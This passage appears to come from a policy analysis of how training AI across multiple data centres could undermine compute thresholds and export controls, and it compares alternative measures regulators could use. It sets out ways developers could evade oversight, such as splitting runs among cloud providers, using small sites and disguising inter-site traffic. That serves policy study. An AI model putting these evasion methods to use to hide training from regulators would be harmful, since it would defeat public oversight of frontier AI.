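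The sites would have to complete a step every 4.8 seconds to process 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days, in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fibre between them, and sending the gradient over the planned links takes another 190 milliseconds. The exchange would therefore add less than 5% to the length of each step, even with ordinary data parallelism and no overlap between communication and computation.

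A rule that counts each site separately would count 23 clusters instead of one system. It would still cover every site, because even the smallest could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision, over five times the capacity threshold in the US executive order.

A developer who wanted to avoid a per-site rule would choose smaller sites. At 30% of its peak speed, a cluster just under the order's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second can perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Two such clusters could match Grok 4's training compute. The whole 10 GW run would need more than 180 sites of this size, each drawing about 54 MW. Epoch AI considered going beyond 1,000 sites and saw little advantage in very small data centres, "except perhaps for concealing them".

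Companies that have no rule to avoid still have good reasons to build large sites. Every additional site needs its own permits and staff, and long-distance links add points of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about 1 GW and to combine sites for runs above 10 GW. Some companies already train across sites on a smaller scale. *Multicluster training* cites Google's account of training Gemini across several sites, with more than one cluster at each.

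### The dispute over compute thresholds

Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His basic objection, which does not depend on interconnects, is that a fixed threshold covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise the threshold to exempt them, they miss smaller models that have become as capable as the large ones used to be. Ball notes that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

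Training across several sites adds a way to evade the rules. SB 1047 would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Ball points out that evaders could also learn from such a rule how to avoid it, by splitting the run into three or four parts and keeping each below the limit for a single facility.

Ball was unsure whether training would work across data centres with different owners or across different types of chip. Both have since worked in experiments, at least at small scale. Covenant AI combined servers from many owners, and Google DeepMind mixed two generations of chips with little effect on quality.

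The best reply to Ball is that his example shows how to evade a limit on each facility, but not a threshold on the whole run. A developer who splits 10²⁶ operations among four data centres still performs 10²⁶ operations and needs as many chips as before. Providers could add the parts together if they compared their records. This reply doesn't answer his point about falling costs. Later versions of SB 1047 tried to address that by adding a second condition, a training cost of $100 million.

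Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, published in March 2025, reaches a calmer conclusion, drawing largely on interviews with two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier models, even when all of each company's data centres are counted together. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of compute, and could share that information to catch a customer who splits a training run between them. Secret data centres and the fibre connecting them would still be conspicuous.

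The part about fibre has aged worst. Google DeepMind has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which takes no new construction. The argument about ownership holds up better at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But that leaves over 4 million H100-equivalents with everyone else, and runs at the legal thresholds need far fewer. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at its peak and costs about $3 million. At 30% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes

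10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 107 racks.

That is about 7,700 chips, which cost $320 million and draw 21 MW. A run at the European threshold takes 11 racks. Many more than a dozen organisations could afford either. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave another reason for caution when he told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips, was too poorly understood to say how far it would spread training out.

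Kryś and colleagues argue that the debate mixes up two developments. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors provide the hardware and no central body controls it. The same methods make both possible, but the policy problems differ.

Distributed training mostly helps the leading companies get around shortages of electricity. These companies remain few, large and known, and they need as many chips as before, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to keep working. Decentralised training could spread capable models to many more people. In a network with no central control, a government might find nobody to hold responsible and no way to stop a training run. Kryś and colleagues note that no project was yet fully decentralised, and they think intervention may prove unnecessary if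 these projects stay far behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

The distinction is useful, but one of Kryś and colleagues' main concerns falls between the two categories. In "compute structuring", a single developer splits a run among several cloud providers to stay below each one's reporting limit. One organisation controls the run, as in distributed training, but the hardware belongs to separate owners who don't know about one another. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking for traffic between the parts of the run, but admit that a developer could disguise it by delaying exchanges. INTELLECT-1's servers communicated only once every 38 minutes even without trying to disguise their traffic.

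### What regulators could measure instead

In a simulation study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that rules should be based on compute and memory thresholds for clusters, backed by chip tracking and other checks. The table compares these measures with the main alternatives.

| Measure | What it counts | Who can observe it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
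| Total training compute | operations used to train one model | the developer; outsiders can only estimate | undeclared runs; gains from better methods |
| Capacity under common control | all the chips one organisation can use, at every site | owners and auditors; analysts, for the largest companies | separate owners who cooperate; front companies |
| Chip memory | how much data a chip or cluster can hold, or how fast it can read it | manufacturers and inspectors | models split over many small machines |
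| Chip registration | who holds each chip, and where | manufacturers, sellers and the registry | smuggled or older chips; gaming cards, if exempt; what the chips do |
| Power use | electricity a site draws or could draw | grid operators; analysts with satellite images and permits | small sites; what the power is for |
| Reporting by cloud providers | who rents chips, how many and for how long | the provider | privately owned chips; customers who split their orders |

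The EU AI Act and SB 53 both set thresholds on total training compute, regardless of interconnect speed. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. All of a run's compute counts, however many sites it is split across. Communication-efficient methods may make a run cross a threshold sooner, since a split run tends to need more compute to reach the same quality.

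Checking compliance is harder. If a developer spreads the 107 racks over eight sites and declares nothing, an inspector who finds one site sees 13 or 14 racks, which could have performed about an eighth of 10²⁶ operations. To show that the run crossed the threshold, the inspector has to show that the other seven sites took part in it. Dedicated high-speed fibre between the sites would be strong evidence, but a few gigabits per second of encrypted traffic through a commercial storage service would look like ordinary business traffic.

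Adding up capacity under common control avoids this problem, because an auditor who knows how many chips a developer has can calculate the most computation they could have done in a given time, even without knowing how they communicate. Analysts can already make rough estimates for the largest companies, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers, wherever the chips are. The resulting limit overstates training compute for any company that also serves users, since many of its chips will be busy with inference. The method also requires knowing who controls which chips. Over 70 participants joined Covenant AI's run without needing permission, and no single owner's total would have revealed the size of the run.

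In Pluralis's system for training over the internet, each machine holds only part of the model, and *Agora* states that no single party ever has all of it. A law that places duties on the developer therefore has to define whether the developer is the company that wrote the software, the contributors, or both.

Memory matters because a data-parallel worker must hold the whole model. Kryś and colleagues recommend that export controls look at memory bandwidth and latency, and note that the fastest memory can account for nearly half the cost of an advanced chip. But with pipeline methods, a developer needs little memory at each site. Macrocosmos trained its 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100s in five data centres, with one 80 GB chip for each stage of each copy. Together, the 48 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, the limit in the draft treaty.

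Registration would catch many of the cases that site-based rules miss, because it tracks the chips wherever they are. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a registry could begin with their sales records. It would be much harder to extend to gaming cards, which made up most of the hardware in Pluralis's run and are bought in large numbers for other purposes. A registry also can't show what a chip is doing, so a regulator would still need a way to tell training from inference.

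Power is the easiest of these measures to observe without the owner's cooperation, at least for large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database, which draws on satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites. The remaining compute is harder to find. The 21 MW run in the example is small by data-centre standards, and each of its eight sites would draw less than 3 MW. More efficient chips will reduce these power requirements further.

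Cloud providers could see much more, including how long a customer rents chips and how much data the chips exchange. If the developer in the example rented from eight providers, each would have a customer with about a thousand chips, which may not look unusual. A shared register of large customers would reveal the total, unless the developer used a different company name for each order. Developers who own their hardware would not appear in the providers' records or the register.

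### Where link speed still helps

Fast links between sites are still good evidence that their owner wants the sites to work together. Transformer quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. A regulator could use such links to decide which sites' compute to add together, provided that sites under common control are never exempt from being counted together just because the links between them are slow.

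Link speed inside a server is still some indication of what a chip can do well. Kryś and colleagues recommend including networking equipment inside servers in export controls, because communication-efficient methods mainly reduce the load on links between servers. Link speed would work better as one part of a broader score than as a condition for control, since the A800 and H800 show that a manufacturer can escape such a condition by slowing one component.

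A score of this kind may suit inference better than training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index that rates inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A government could therefore better estimate how many agents a data centre could run if it knew the centre's link speeds as well as its operations per second.

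Low traffic caps, the other remaining use, could support a compute threshold by making it harder to combine registered islands in secret. The regulator would still have to know where the islands are, which again requires some record of the chips.
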